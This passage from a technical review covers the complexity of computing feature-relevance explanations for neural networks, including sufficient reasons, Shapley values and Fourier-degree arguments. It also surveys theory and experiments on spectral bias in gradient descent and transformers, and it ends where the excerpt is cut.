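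The same reduction works for value functions that mask a feature by setting it to 0 instead of a random value, because the masked input's score is again the number of edges inside S. One run of the network then evaluates a set exactly, but the search is still NP-hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves a stronger result for neural networks in general. When masked features take fixed baseline values, it is NP-hard even to approximate, within a factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, the size of the smallest set that preserves the decision.

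This hardness does not apply to a yes-or-no decision of exact low degree, because such a decision can depend on only a few features. At degree 3 it depends on at most 12, and a computer can try all 4,096 subsets. Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical as the degree rises, since at degree 5 the limit is 80 features, which allows about 10^24 subsets. The edge score can depend on all n features because it takes many different values.

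### Sets that guarantee the decision

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose scores have low degree by design. A neural additive model sums the outputs of several small networks, each of which takes one feature as input. In an any-order model, each small network can take several features, and the order is the largest number that any of them takes. A function of k two-valued features has degree at most k, so the degree of the score is at most the order. The decision is "yes" if the score is at least zero.

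The task is to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision however the other features change. Some versions only consider changes within a small distance of the original input. At order one, this can be done with a linear number of calls to a network verifier, a program that proves a property of a network for a whole range of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues' main theorem is that at some constant order the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general.

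Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems of deciding whether there is some u for which every v passes an efficient test. Here u is a small set of features, v is a way of filling in the rest, and the test is to run the network. Problems in NP involve only finding whether some u passes a test, with no requirement over every v. Complexity theorists expect that a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem can't be solved even with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver.

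The printed proof has a gap. It starts from a problem about logical formulas in which every term has bounded length and one term contains every variable, so the formulas can have only a bounded number of variables and the problem isn't hard. But the theorem is true, and a direct construction from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem proves it at order three. That problem is to decide, given an OR of terms with at most three literals each, whether some setting of the variables x1 to xp makes the formula true for every setting of y1 to yq.

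1. Give each x_i two features, a "true" flag and a "false" flag, both with the value 1 in the input. Give each y_j one feature.
2. Add 1 to the score for every satisfied term. A term that needs x_i to be true reads its true flag, and a term that needs x_i to be false reads its false flag.
3. For every x_i with both flags at 0, subtract a penalty larger than the number of terms. Then subtract ½ from the total.
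4. Ask for a set of at most p features that guarantees the decision.

If a set leaves both flags of some x_i free, setting both to 0 makes the score negative. So a set of p features can guarantee a "yes" only if it contains exactly one flag for each x_i and none of the y's, which amounts to choosing a value for every x_i. With the free flags at 0, the score is positive exactly when the formula is true, so the formula must be true for every y. Conversely, any good choice of the x's gives a set that works. (The y's take values in the input that satisfy their part of one term, so that the input's own decision is "yes".)

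### Two ways to recover tractability

Refaeli and colleagues recover tractability in one of two ways. The first is to ask for a stronger guarantee, called strong sufficiency, in which every small network gets its own private copy of each free feature. Their example has three features with values 0 or 1, the input (1, 0, 1), and two components with these outputs:

| Value of x2 | Component reading x1 and x2, with x1 = 1 | Component reading x2 and x3, with x3 = 1 | Sum |
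|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Fixing x1 and x3 guarantees a positive score, because the sum is 1 for either value of x2. But with private copies, the first component can use x2 = 0 while the second uses x2 = 1, and the sum is −4. So the set is sufficient but not strongly sufficient. Private copies are useful because the worst case for the whole model is the sum of the worst cases for its components, so a verifier can bound each one separately. An integer program then chooses the smallest set whose total loss is no larger than the original score.

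The second way is to restrict how the interactions overlap. Suppose two features are connected whenever some component uses both, and every connected group has at most s features. Merging the components within each group then leaves blocks that share no features. Private copies therefore make no difference, and the method finds the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision in the ordinary sense.

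In both settings, "tractable" means that the number of solver calls grows linearly with model size, but each call may still have to solve an NP-hard problem. For two-valued features and a constant s, a polynomial-time algorithm works without the solver. It computes the smallest loss from freeing one, two or more features in each block, then combines the blocks one at a time, recording the smallest total loss for each total number of free features.

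Refaeli and colleagues compared both methods with two greedy methods on nine tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features, using models of order two. The greedy methods remove one feature at a time and check the decision with the same verifier. In the sparse setting, Refaeli and colleagues' method found the smallest sets on average on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. On German Credit, its sets contained 31 per cent of the features, compared with 55 and 66 per cent for the greedy methods. On California Housing, which has only eight features, the sizes were nearly the same and the greedy methods were about five times faster. The method for strong sufficiency was fastest on eight datasets but found the smallest sets on only four.

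Higher-order models were much harder to explain. On the Bike Sharing data, raising the order of a sparse model from two to four increased its accuracy from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent, but the method then produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 32 per cent of the inputs, compared with nearly all of them at order two.

The researchers themselves imposed the sparse structure on these models. For two small medical datasets, they instead trained an ordinary network, detected its main interactions and fitted an additive model using those interactions. The largest connected groups had three or four features, which suits the method well. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points on each dataset. The guarantee covers the fitted model, not the original network.

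### From a score to a decision

Comparing a degree-one score with a threshold can produce a decision of degree n, as it does for majority, and the weight at high degrees then falls off slowly. For large n, *Linear Sketching over F_2* (2016) gives majority's squared weight at each odd degree k as about (2/π)^{3/2} · k^{−3/2}. Adding up the degrees above d gives

tail weight ≈ 0.51/√d.

Halving the tail requires quadrupling the degree. A tail of 10 per cent requires degree 26, and a tail of 1 per cent requires about degree 2,600. Even for the 10 per cent tail, a hundred features have about 10^24 products of degree 26 or less.

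Unequal weights can't make the tail shrink much more slowly than this. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, proves that if each vote flips with probability ε, the result of a weighted majority changes with probability at most 2√ε. By Zhao's bound on tail weight, the weight at degree d and above is then at most 4.7/√d. *Biased halfspaces, noise sensitivity, and local Chernoff inequalities* (2017) reports that for any threshold decision that is "yes" on half of all inputs, more than half of the weight is known to be at degree one, and that researchers conjecture this share is never below majority's 64 per cent. So the weight of these decisions is weakly concentrated on low degree, and a long tail remains above any small d.

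A high-degree decision can still be easy to explain. In a weighted vote, the decision may have degree n, but the features that contribute most towards it still form the best set of any given size. Suppose a set contains feature i but not feature j, which contributes more. If j replaces i, the free feature can still take either of two values, and both the higher and the lower of the two possible totals are at least as favourable as before, so the decision stays the same at least as often. Apart from borderline cases, the smallest δ-relevant set can then be found by sorting the features and estimating a few probabilities by sampling. The degree of the score matters more for this search than the degree of the decision.

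### Exact Shapley values

Logistic regression replaces the threshold with a smooth S-shaped function that turns a degree-one score into a probability between 0 and 1. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing exact Shapley values for this model is #P-hard, even when the features are independent and uniformly random. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for the score itself and for factorization machines, which add pairwise interactions to a linear score.

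The proof starts from the fact that the Shapley values at an input x add up to the model's output F(x) minus the average of F over all inputs. One run of the model gives F(x), so anyone who can compute the Shapley values exactly can also compute the average. If the features are independent, the Shapley values can also be computed from averages. Computing the average under n + 1 slightly different distributions gives a system of linear equations, and its solution contains the sums of v(S) over all sets of each size. These sums are enough to calculate the Shapley values.

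It remains to show that the average output of a logistic regression is hard to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues do this by reduction from counting the ways to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The connection is easiest to see when the weights are the listed numbers, scaled up until the curve is almost a step. We compute the average output once with the step just below zero and once with it just above. The difference is the share of sign patterns that make the numbers sum to zero, and each such pattern is an equal division of the list.

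With 100 numbers, one extra pattern changes the average by only 2^(−100). An exact calculation has to include this difference, but an explanation doesn't need to. As with any function, we can estimate Shapley values by revealing the features in randomly sampled orders. Because the output lies between 0 and 1, about 1,060 pairs of runs are enough to estimate one Shapley value to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence. Detecting a change of 2^(−100) this way would take roughly 2^200 runs.

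Low degree doesn't make exact Shapley values easy to compute when the features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a function of degree one that returns the value of a single feature. If the other features each depend on this feature but are otherwise independent of one another, deciding whether this feature's Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. If the distribution is a table of training examples, computing Shapley values exactly is #P-hard for the same kind of function. Sampling still works for such a table, because one can find the conditional averages for any given order of the features by going through its rows.

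### Guarantees for every input

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines relevance by a stricter, logical standard. A sufficient reason, also called an implicant, is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision. It is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. For example, if a function returns the majority of its first three bits and ignores the fourth, and all four are 1, the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The first three features are relevant, the fourth is not, and none is necessary.

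To decide whether a feature is necessary, it is enough to check whether all the other features together are a sufficient reason. Relevance is harder to decide because there can be exponentially many minimal reasons. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for monotone classifiers, where raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. A proposed reason is easy to check for these classifiers by giving the free features their least favourable values. For formulas that are an OR of ANDs, deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

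A small tail weight doesn't make any of this easier. Suppose relevance is hard to determine for a decision g at some input x with g(x) = −1. (If g(x) = +1, we can swap the labels.) Let f be a decision with 20 additional features, called guards, that equals g when all the guards are −1 and equals +1 otherwise. Then f is −1 on fewer than one input in a million, so it is almost constant and its tail weight above degree 0 is less than four in a million.

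Now we explain f at x with all the guards at −1. If any guard is free, the decision can change to +1, so every sufficient reason contains all 20 guards and a sufficient reason for g. An original feature is therefore relevant to f exactly when it is relevant to g, and determining this is as hard as before. The same argument works for δ-relevant sets with δ above ½, since a single free guard changes the decision at least half the time. So finding small δ-relevant sets also remains NP^PP-hard, however small the tail.

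These difficult inputs make up less than a millionth of all inputs, but they can still matter, because natural photographs are far rarer than that under uniform noise. A network could be nearly constant on random pixels and highly complicated on photographs, and its tail weight under the uniform distribution would barely reflect that complexity.

### Guarantees for most inputs

The problem becomes easier if an algorithm may fail on a few inputs. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for any yes-or-no decision with two-valued features, given query access. For most uniformly random inputs, it finds a set of features that preserves the decision with probability at least 1 − ε. The size of this set is polynomial in C(f), the size of the smallest set that guarantees the decision, averaged over all inputs. The running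 time is polynomial in C(f) and the number of features. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and doesn't have to find the smallest set for each input.

The algorithm builds the set one feature at a time:

1. For each feature, estimate how much fixing it would reduce the function's noise sensitivity, averaged over the feature's two values.
2. Choose the feature with the largest reduction and fix it at its value in x.
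3. Repeat with the function that remains, up to a chosen number of steps k.
4. Test the resulting set on random completions of the input.

Different inputs lead to different sequences of choices, which together form a decision tree of depth k. The tree may have 2^k leaves, too many to write down, but an explanation needs only the path that x follows. A theorem by Smyth shows that if C(f) is small, some shallow decision tree approximates f, and an earlier result about trees grown by this greedy rule shows that the algorithm's tree is accurate too.

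Choosing features by noise sensitivity avoids a problem with methods such as Anchors, which greedily add the feature that most improves the probability of preserving the decision. For the parity of two unknown features, fixing either one alone leaves this probability at ½, just as fixing an idle feature does. This gives the search no basis for choosing between them, so it may include all the idle features. Fixing one of the two parity features does reduce the noise sensitivity, so Blanc and colleagues' rule finds them.

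The bounds are far too loose for practical use. When the error and failure rate are both 10 per cent, chaining the paper's bounds gives a set size of 10^57 · C(f)^6, ignoring constant factors. The paper's theorem also assumes uniformly random inputs.

If a function has exactly low degree, C(f) is small because few features are relevant. C(f) can still be large if the function is only concentrated on low degrees, as a majority vote is. With 10,001 features, guaranteeing the result of the vote requires fixing 5,001 of them. Preserving the result with probability 0.9 takes only about 128 agreeing votes, but this number grows with the square root of the number of features. Explanations of a concentrated function can therefore be long even when they are easy to find.

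### One set for all inputs

Another option is to look for a single set of features that works well on average over all inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, measure such a set by the probability of preserving the decision, averaged over the inputs whose values it holds fixed. For uniformly random bits, this average is

½ + ½ · Σ over sets T inside S of f̂(T)².

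For a single input, the sum contains signed terms, so adding a feature can lower the probability. Averaging over inputs turns these terms into squares, so adding a feature can never lower the average probability. For Maj3, the average is 0.5 with nothing fixed, then rises to 0.625, 0.75 and 1 as the three bits are added. The last bit adds the most because it completes the three-way product. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average is supermodular when the features are independent, meaning that a feature's contribution never shrinks as the set grows.

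Because adding a feature never lowers the average, a simple deletion procedure works. It starts with all the features, repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the average least, and stops when any further removal would take the average below δ. No smaller set inside the result can reach δ. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, whatever its degree. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that the corresponding problem for a single input is NP-hard even for decision trees.

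Finding the smallest set overall is still hard at degree two. Squaring the coefficients of the edge score changes nothing, since they are all 0 or 1, so the averaged problem is again to find the k vertices with the most edges between them. Supermodularity gives only approximation guarantees, which depend on how sharply a feature's contribution grows as other features are added. A set chosen this way also describes the model as a whole, so it may explain a particular decision badly.

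In their 2025 paper on self-explaining networks, Bassan and colleagues change the training so that no search is needed afterwards. Their network has a second output that marks a set of features for each input. During training, a second pass masks everything outside this set, and the loss penalises both changes in the prediction and large sets. In their tests on images and text, this produced small sets much faster than searching a finished network, with similar accuracy. However, the method does not guarantee that a marked set is the smallest possible or that it preserves the decision on a new input.

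## Theorems on which functions gradient descent learns first

The proofs so far assume that the function already has low degree or a small tail. A separate body of theory studies whether gradient descent produces such functions. Early results, from around 2019, show that extremely wide networks take longer to fit a product of features when its degree is higher. Later theorems, which don't assume extreme width, show that degree is often the wrong measure of how hard a function is to learn.

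### The kernel argument

Suppose we train a network g by gradient descent on its squared error against a target function g*, using every possible input at every step. If g is very wide, we can calculate almost exactly how it changes during training.

1. Close to the starting weights θ₀, the output is nearly linear in the weights: g(x; θ) ≈ g(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇g(x; θ₀), where ∇g lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight.
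2. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the target, so this approximation holds throughout training. Jacot and co-workers proved in 2018 that it becomes exact as the width goes to infinity.
3. A step that corrects the output at input y therefore changes the output at input x in proportion to K(x, y) = ∇g(x; θ₀) · ∇g(y; θ₀). This function is the neural tangent kernel, and it stays fixed during training.
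4. If e_t is the error g − g* after t steps and η is the learning rate, then e_{t+1} = e_t − 2η·K e_t, where K e_t at x is the average of K(x, y)·e_t(y) over all inputs y.

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, worked out what this kernel does to functions of two-valued features. In a fully connected network with random Gaussian starting weights, K(x, y) depends only on the lengths of x and y and the angle between them. Inputs made of ±1 values all have the same length, so only the number of features on which x and y agree matters. Write z_i = x_i·y_i, which is 1 where they agree and −1 where they don't. Then y_i = x_i·z_i, and the product of the features in S at y equals the product at x times the product at z. Averaging over y gives

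K χ_S = μ_k · χ_S, with k = |S|,

where χ_S is the product of the features in S, and μ_k is the average of K times the product at z. Applying the kernel to a product thus only multiplies it by a number. In the language of linear algebra, every product is an eigenfunction of the kernel and μ_k is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue depends on the degree alone, because the kernel counts agreements without regard to which features agree.

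Each Fourier coefficient of the error therefore shrinks independently of the others. After t steps, the error on a product of degree k is its starting value times

(1 − 2ημ_k)^t.

The easiest case to calculate is a kernel with eigenvalue μ_k = ρ^k at degree k, which Yang and Salman mention as familiar from Boolean analysis. With ρ = ½, the eigenvalue is 1/2 at degree one and 1/32 at degree five, so a degree-five product takes about sixteen times as long to learn as a degree-one product. With η = 0.05, the error on a degree-one product falls to 1 per cent of its starting value in 90 steps. The error on a degree-five product is still at 75 per cent after 90 steps and reaches 1 per cent after 1,472.

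The gap is far wider for the kernels of real architectures. Yang and Salman show that with n inputs, μ_k scales as n^(−k) for any fixed k when n is large. With 100 features, ignoring constant factors, each additional degree makes a product take 100 times as long to fit, so degree five takes on the order of a hundred million times as long as degree one. The leading eigenvalues are nearly the same for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere or from a Gaussian distribution.

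The amount of data, as well as training time, limits which products a kernel method can learn. There are about n^k/k! products of degree k, all with the same eigenvalue, so the kernel doesn't favour any of them. For 576 inputs, the pixels of a 24 × 24 image, Yang and Salman count about 5 × 10^11 products of degree five. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, has about 15 million images. A kernel method trained on N examples can change its output only by a combination of N fixed functions, one for each example. Averaged over all products of degree k, those functions capture at most a share N/(n choose k) of a product's squared weight. With 100 features and a million examples, that limit is 1.3 per cent at degree five. If the target is a single product of five features, a kernel method can't take advantage of the other 95 being irrelevant.

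### Where the ordering fails

Yang and Salman also found that the ordering by degree is only partly true. What they could prove for all fully connected networks is

μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ … and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ …,

with no general rule for comparing an even degree with an odd one. Consider a network without bias terms whose neurons apply erf, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero. Reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of its output, so its expansion contains only products of odd degree. Such a network can learn x1x2x3 but never x1x2.

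Even within the odd degrees, the ordering may not favour lower degrees, since "≥" allows all the eigenvalues to be equal. Yang and Salman calculated the eigenvalues for a 32-layer erf network with large weights and seven inputs, and found that all the odd degrees had the same eigenvalue. A random network of this kind spreads its expected squared weight equally over the odd-degree eigenfunctions, with 34 per cent of it above degree three. This calculation uses the conjugate kernel, which describes random networks before training and networks where training changes only the last layer. It doesn't show that the same network would lack a bias toward low degrees if every layer were trained.

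The starting function matters because training removes its high-degree part as slowly as it adds the target's. Valle-Pérez and co-workers had reported that random networks strongly favour simple functions. Yang and Salman repeated the experiment with 10,000 random networks on seven inputs. When the networks used ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, a single function accounted for more than 10 per cent of the sample. With erf neurons and large weights, no function occurred twice.

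The choice of neuron also matters for ordinary frequencies. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) analyses a one-layer network with a single continuous input, in which only the output weights train. With ReLU neurons, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as the fourth power of the width. For 100 neurons, this makes the most rapidly oscillating component roughly a hundred million times slower to fit than the smoothest. Replacing ReLU with a "hat" function, which rises from zero to one and falls back to zero, keeps the ratio bounded at any width. This removes the bias, as Hong and colleagues confirmed in trained networks. So gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee spectral bias, which also depends on the architecture and starting weights.

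### Staircases and leaps

A network of ordinary width changes its internal features as it learns, which a fixed kernel cannot do. As a result, low-degree terms in the target can make higher-degree terms much easier to find.

Take the target x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and a neuron σ(w·x) whose weights are all close to zero. The gradient for the weight w_i is proportional to the average of

target × x_i × σ′(w·x),

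where σ′ is the slope of the neuron's response. At first σ′ is nearly constant, so the gradient measures how well each single feature correlates with the target. Only x1 does, and w1 grows. Now σ′ varies with x1, and the average for x2 picks up the term x1x2, so w2 grows. The same thing then happens with x3. Each term acts as a step up to the next.

If the target is x1x2x3 alone, no single feature correlates with it. The gradient for w3 depends on how much σ′ varies with the product x1x2, and this variation is of the order of w1·w2. Random starting weights in a network with n inputs typically have size 1/√n, so the variation is about 1/n. For a product of k features, it is about n^(−(k−1)/2). The network starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the error is still large.

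*The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition under which a two-layer network can learn a function that depends on only a few of n input features. A function has the property if the products in its expansion can be ordered so that each contains at most one feature that hasn't appeared before. The property is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning the function in a single pass through the data, with a number of examples proportional to n. This result holds in a large-width limit where the network's learned features still change during training, unlike in the kernel limit.

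The leap extends this to targets with gaps in the staircase. For a given order of the products, find the largest number of new features that any one product introduces. The leap is the smallest value of this number over all possible orders. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that the time needed to learn a function of a few features scales, up to logarithmic factors, as

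n^max(leap, 2).

| Target | Degree | Leap | Conjectured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4 | 4 | 1 | n² |
| Majority of three bits | 3 | 1 | n² |
| x1 + x1x2x3x4 | 4 | 3 | n³ |
| x1x2x3x4 | 4 | 4 | n⁴ |

Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning a class of functions on Gaussian inputs, under extra technical assumptions about the training. In their proof, the network moves from one saddle point to the next and learns the relevant features in sequence.

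In general, a function whose coefficients have no special reason to be zero has leap one, whatever its degree. The AND of ten features, for example, has degree ten, but all of its 1,024 coefficients are nonzero, so its leap is one. Theory therefore gives no grounds for expecting a trained network to stop at low degree, as long as its target depends on few features. Having few relevant features may help with computing feature relevance, since a function of ten features is easy to explain once someone has found the ten. It would be easy to explain mostly because it has few relevant features, and its degree would matter little.

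The leap is also specific to training with squared error and fresh examples at each step. Work from 2024 on a related Gaussian problem found that reusing examples can avoid much of the difficulty, because the network can then use transformed versions of the labels, such as their squares. This shouldn't help with yes-or-no targets, because any function of a ±1 label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so no transformation can expose a lower-degree term.

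### Why parity is hard

Parity is the extreme case, a single product with no staircase. It also has the greatest total influence of any function. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) showed that gradient descent with random starting weights and added noise fails on a parity of randomly chosen, unknown features. Such results rely on the obstacle Zhao describes for methods that learn from approximate averages, so they show only that each such method fails on some parity.

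Networks are also hard to train on one particular parity known in advance, such as the parity of all the inputs, and such an argument can't explain why. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove this difficulty for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network can compute the parity of the features in S exactly with only |S| + 1 neurons and modest weights, so the difficulty lies in finding the weights. Training starts from Gaussian weights, follows the exact average gradient and adds a little Gaussian noise at every step. Unless the width, the number of steps or some other setting is exponential in |S|, the correlation between the network and the parity almost certainly stays below exp(−|S|/18).

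The proof comes down to a question about Fourier coefficients. The gradient for one neuron's weights is, in essence, the coefficient at S of the threshold function that indicates whether the neuron is active. For a neuron with equal weights on 101 features, which computes their majority, the coefficient at the full set is about 0.04. But for random Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the squared coefficient is on average less than

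6 · exp(−|S|/4),

so a typical coefficient at 101 features is below 0.00001.

To get this bound, they rewrite the average squared coefficient as an average over two random inputs x and y. The quantity averaged is the product of the two inputs' parities and the probability that a random neuron is active on both. That probability depends only on x·y, so they expand it as a power series in x·y. No term in a power below |S| can contain every feature in S, so these powers average to zero when multiplied by the two parities. Only powers of |S| and above remain, and their contribution is exponentially small.

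With gradients this small, the added noise dominates. The weights take a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach the rare region where the gradient is large.

The theorem is quantitatively weak. For 1,000 neurons, 2,000 inputs, noise of standard deviation 0.01 and a million steps, its conditions hold only for parities of about 1,500 features or more. It also uses a correlation loss instead of the usual squared error. For squared error, Shoshani and Shamir can prove the result only for a single neuron, and their method doesn't cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where the noise comes from the choice of examples. Some restriction on the architecture is unavoidable, because Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that a network contrived to carry out Gaussian elimination while it trains can learn any parity by stochastic gradient descent. Later experiments show that less contrived networks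 can also learn some parities.

### Inputs that are not uniform

The leap and the parity theorems for Boolean targets assume that the features are independent and that each is +1 half the time. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) keeps the features independent but gives each one a random bias. A two-layer ReLU network then needs only about n² examples to learn any function of a few features. With high probability over the biases, most of these functions have leap one.

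A product of three features shows why. If each feature has mean m, we can write x_i = m + (x_i − m) and multiply out:

x1x2x3 = m³ + m²·[(x1 − m) + (x2 − m) + (x3 − m)] + terms of higher degree.

Biased inputs create the degree-one terms that the staircase needs. When m = ½, each feature is +1 three-quarters of the time, and each of these terms has coefficient ¼. Under uniform inputs, m is zero and these terms vanish.

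The coefficient for a product of k features is m^(k−1), which doesn't depend on n but falls exponentially with k. With m = ½, it is 1/16 for five features and about 10^(−30) for a hundred. So biased inputs make parities of a few features easy to learn, but the parity of all the inputs remains hard. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that because nature is noisy, results like theirs may help explain why gradient methods work as well as they do.

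This result is a problem for the proposal that training makes relevance tractable. Real features are seldom balanced, so a network can easily learn x1x2x3x4x5 from its training data. Under uniform inputs, all of that function's weight is at degree five. An explanation method that fills in missing features uniformly would therefore have to handle a high-degree function, even though the network learned it through low-degree terms under its own data. Filling in features with independent random values made the formulas for relevance simple, but it also removes the imbalance that made the function learnable.

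### Sensitive functions in transformers

The results for fully connected kernels and two-layer networks do not apply to transformers, the architecture that language models use. A transformer combines information from different positions in its input by attention, which takes weighted averages over those positions. Changing one input usually moves an average over n positions by only about 1/n. Parity flips when any single bit changes, so a transformer must magnify these small differences to compute it.

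*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the magnification to large weights or to layer normalisation, which divides a position's activations by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, the division magnifies small differences. With weights of fixed size, the average squared magnification needed for parity grows with the input length n, at nearly the rate of √n. But slight changes to the weights move a near-zero standard deviation away from zero, so a transformer that computes parity is fragile, and its weights lie at a sharp, isolated minimum of the loss.

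Their main theorem measures this fragility. Shift all the weights by a small random amount and record the average squared change in the output. For a transformer with ±1 outputs, whose width is more than twelve times its number of layers, this change on long enough inputs is at least about

total influence / n,

less a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. It holds however small the shift is, though a smaller shift may need longer inputs. For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the squared change if a correct ±1 output is replaced by 0. So a tiny shift is enough to wipe out the network's knowledge of parity. For majority, the total influence grows only as √n, so the bound goes to zero and the theorem predicts no difficulty.

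Total influence is the average degree weighted by squared coefficients, so Hahn and Rofin interpret the theorem as a bias towards low degree. The bias concerns degrees that grow in proportion to the input length. A function of 1,000 bits with all its weight at degree 50 gives a bound of 0.05, and one with a tenth of its weight there and the rest at degree one gives about 0.006. The efficient algorithms need the weight above degree three or five to be small, and the theorem does not rule out a large weight there.

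Under Hahn and Rofin's argument, a transformer can also compute parity in stages. If it writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends on only two values and has low sensitivity, although the complete procedure still has degree n. A limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass therefore doesn't apply to a language model that can write out intermediate steps.

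Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthen the geometric argument in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, but their result is less closely connected with degree. It concerns inputs with sensitivity zero, where no single bit flip changes the output. They prove that almost every random setting of a sufficiently wide transformer's weights gives many such inputs once the input is long enough. Parity has none, so the set of weights that compute it for all lengths with a fixed margin has zero volume.

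Like parity, the function that copies the first bit has no inputs where every single-bit flip leaves the output unchanged, because flipping the first bit always changes it. The theorem therefore excludes both, although copying has degree one. Majority has high degree but isn't excluded, because most inputs aren't close to a tie. Kövér and colleagues note that transformers easily learn to copy the first bit at practical lengths, so the theorem takes effect only at longer lengths. The volume of weights that compute a function at random initialisation is thus an unreliable guide to whether training finds it, and functions with more volume don't consistently have lower degree.

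Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity criterion with six other theories of what transformers can do. They trained four-layer transformers on inputs of up to 256 symbols and graded each task as solved or not. The sensitivity theory was right about six of the nine tasks it covers, including parity and majority. On parity, the networks failed to fit even the training examples, which suggests that the obstacle is in the optimisation. All three errors were low-sensitivity tasks that the transformers failed to learn, such as adding binary numbers, so the theory was more reliable when it predicted failure than when it predicted success. For pretrained language models answering without intermediate reasoning, the theory was right about only two of seven tasks.

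### From an order of learning to a bound on the result

In the kernel theory, any component with a positive eigenvalue is learned eventually. In the earlier example with ρ = ½, suppose the target has 90 per cent of its weight at degree one and 10 per cent at degree five. If the network's output starts at zero, the output's tail weight above degree one is 0.7 per cent after 90 steps and 9.8 per cent after 1,472 steps, practically the same as the target's. We can infer from the order of learning that the tail arrives late, but not how large it becomes, which depends on the target and on when training stops.

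Bounding the tail of the finished network therefore requires knowing something about the data, for example that the true labels are close to a low-degree function. Similarly, on Hahn and Rofin's theory, transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity. With a limited training set, the network might fill in the unseen inputs with the lowest-degree function that fits the examples. Experiments have tested this on small problems, but the kernel formula doesn't determine whether it happens, because it assumes training on every input.

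The theorems also don't cover the networks that people want explained. The kernel results require extremely wide networks, the leap and parity results use shallow ones, and the transformer theorems describe very long inputs and the shape of the loss, but not how training proceeds. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) still calls spectral bias a hypothesis. The kernel argument also describes the network's numerical score, and thresholding that score can add a long tail, as it does for majority.

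None of these theorems concerns the value function of a single input, which most explanation methods analyse. Most masked versions of a sentence are unlike anything in the training data, so the speed at which the network fitted its training examples does not bound how many words interact in the value function.

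## Experiments on networks trained on known functions

When researchers choose the target function, they can compare a trained network's Fourier coefficients with the target's. With ten binary inputs, this takes only 1,024 runs of the network. The comparison shows whether the network's low-degree terms match the target's, and how much high-degree weight the network has when training stops, which the theorems on training don't determine.

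### Five terms on ten inputs

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) trained networks on known functions in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, two years before they proposed their Fourier algorithm for SHAP values. Each target function was a sum of five products of inputs, one of each degree from one to five, with equal coefficients, so a fifth of the function's weight lay at each degree. They drew five such targets, sampled five training sets of 200 inputs for each, and trained a five-layer fully connected network on each set from five random starts. They averaged the results over the 125 runs.

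The networks learned the low-degree terms first and never learned the high-degree ones. They also learned low-degree terms that the target doesn't contain. At degrees two and three, the error in the networks' coefficients fell and then rose, while their total weight at those degrees kept growing.

This may be because a network can fit the training data without using the degree-five term. There are 386 products of degree four or less, which is usually more than enough to fit 200 values exactly, so a mixture of them can match the degree-five term on the 200 training inputs.

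These networks had little weight at high degrees, as the proposal requires, but they were not sparse. The target had five terms, and the networks added many other low-degree terms. An algorithm that needs a short list of coefficients would therefore have more difficulty with the network than with the target. The extra terms also add to the influences of the features in them. Gorji and colleagues contrast the networks with ensembles of decision trees, whose expansions are exactly sparse.

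### Training for sparsity

To correct both faults, Gorji and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss equal to the sum of the absolute values of the network's Fourier coefficients. This favours a few large coefficients over many small ones. A single coefficient of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while a hundred coefficients of 0.1, which have the same sum of squares, add 10.

Computing the exact penalty requires running the network on all 2^n inputs at every training step. Their method, HashWH, approximates it:

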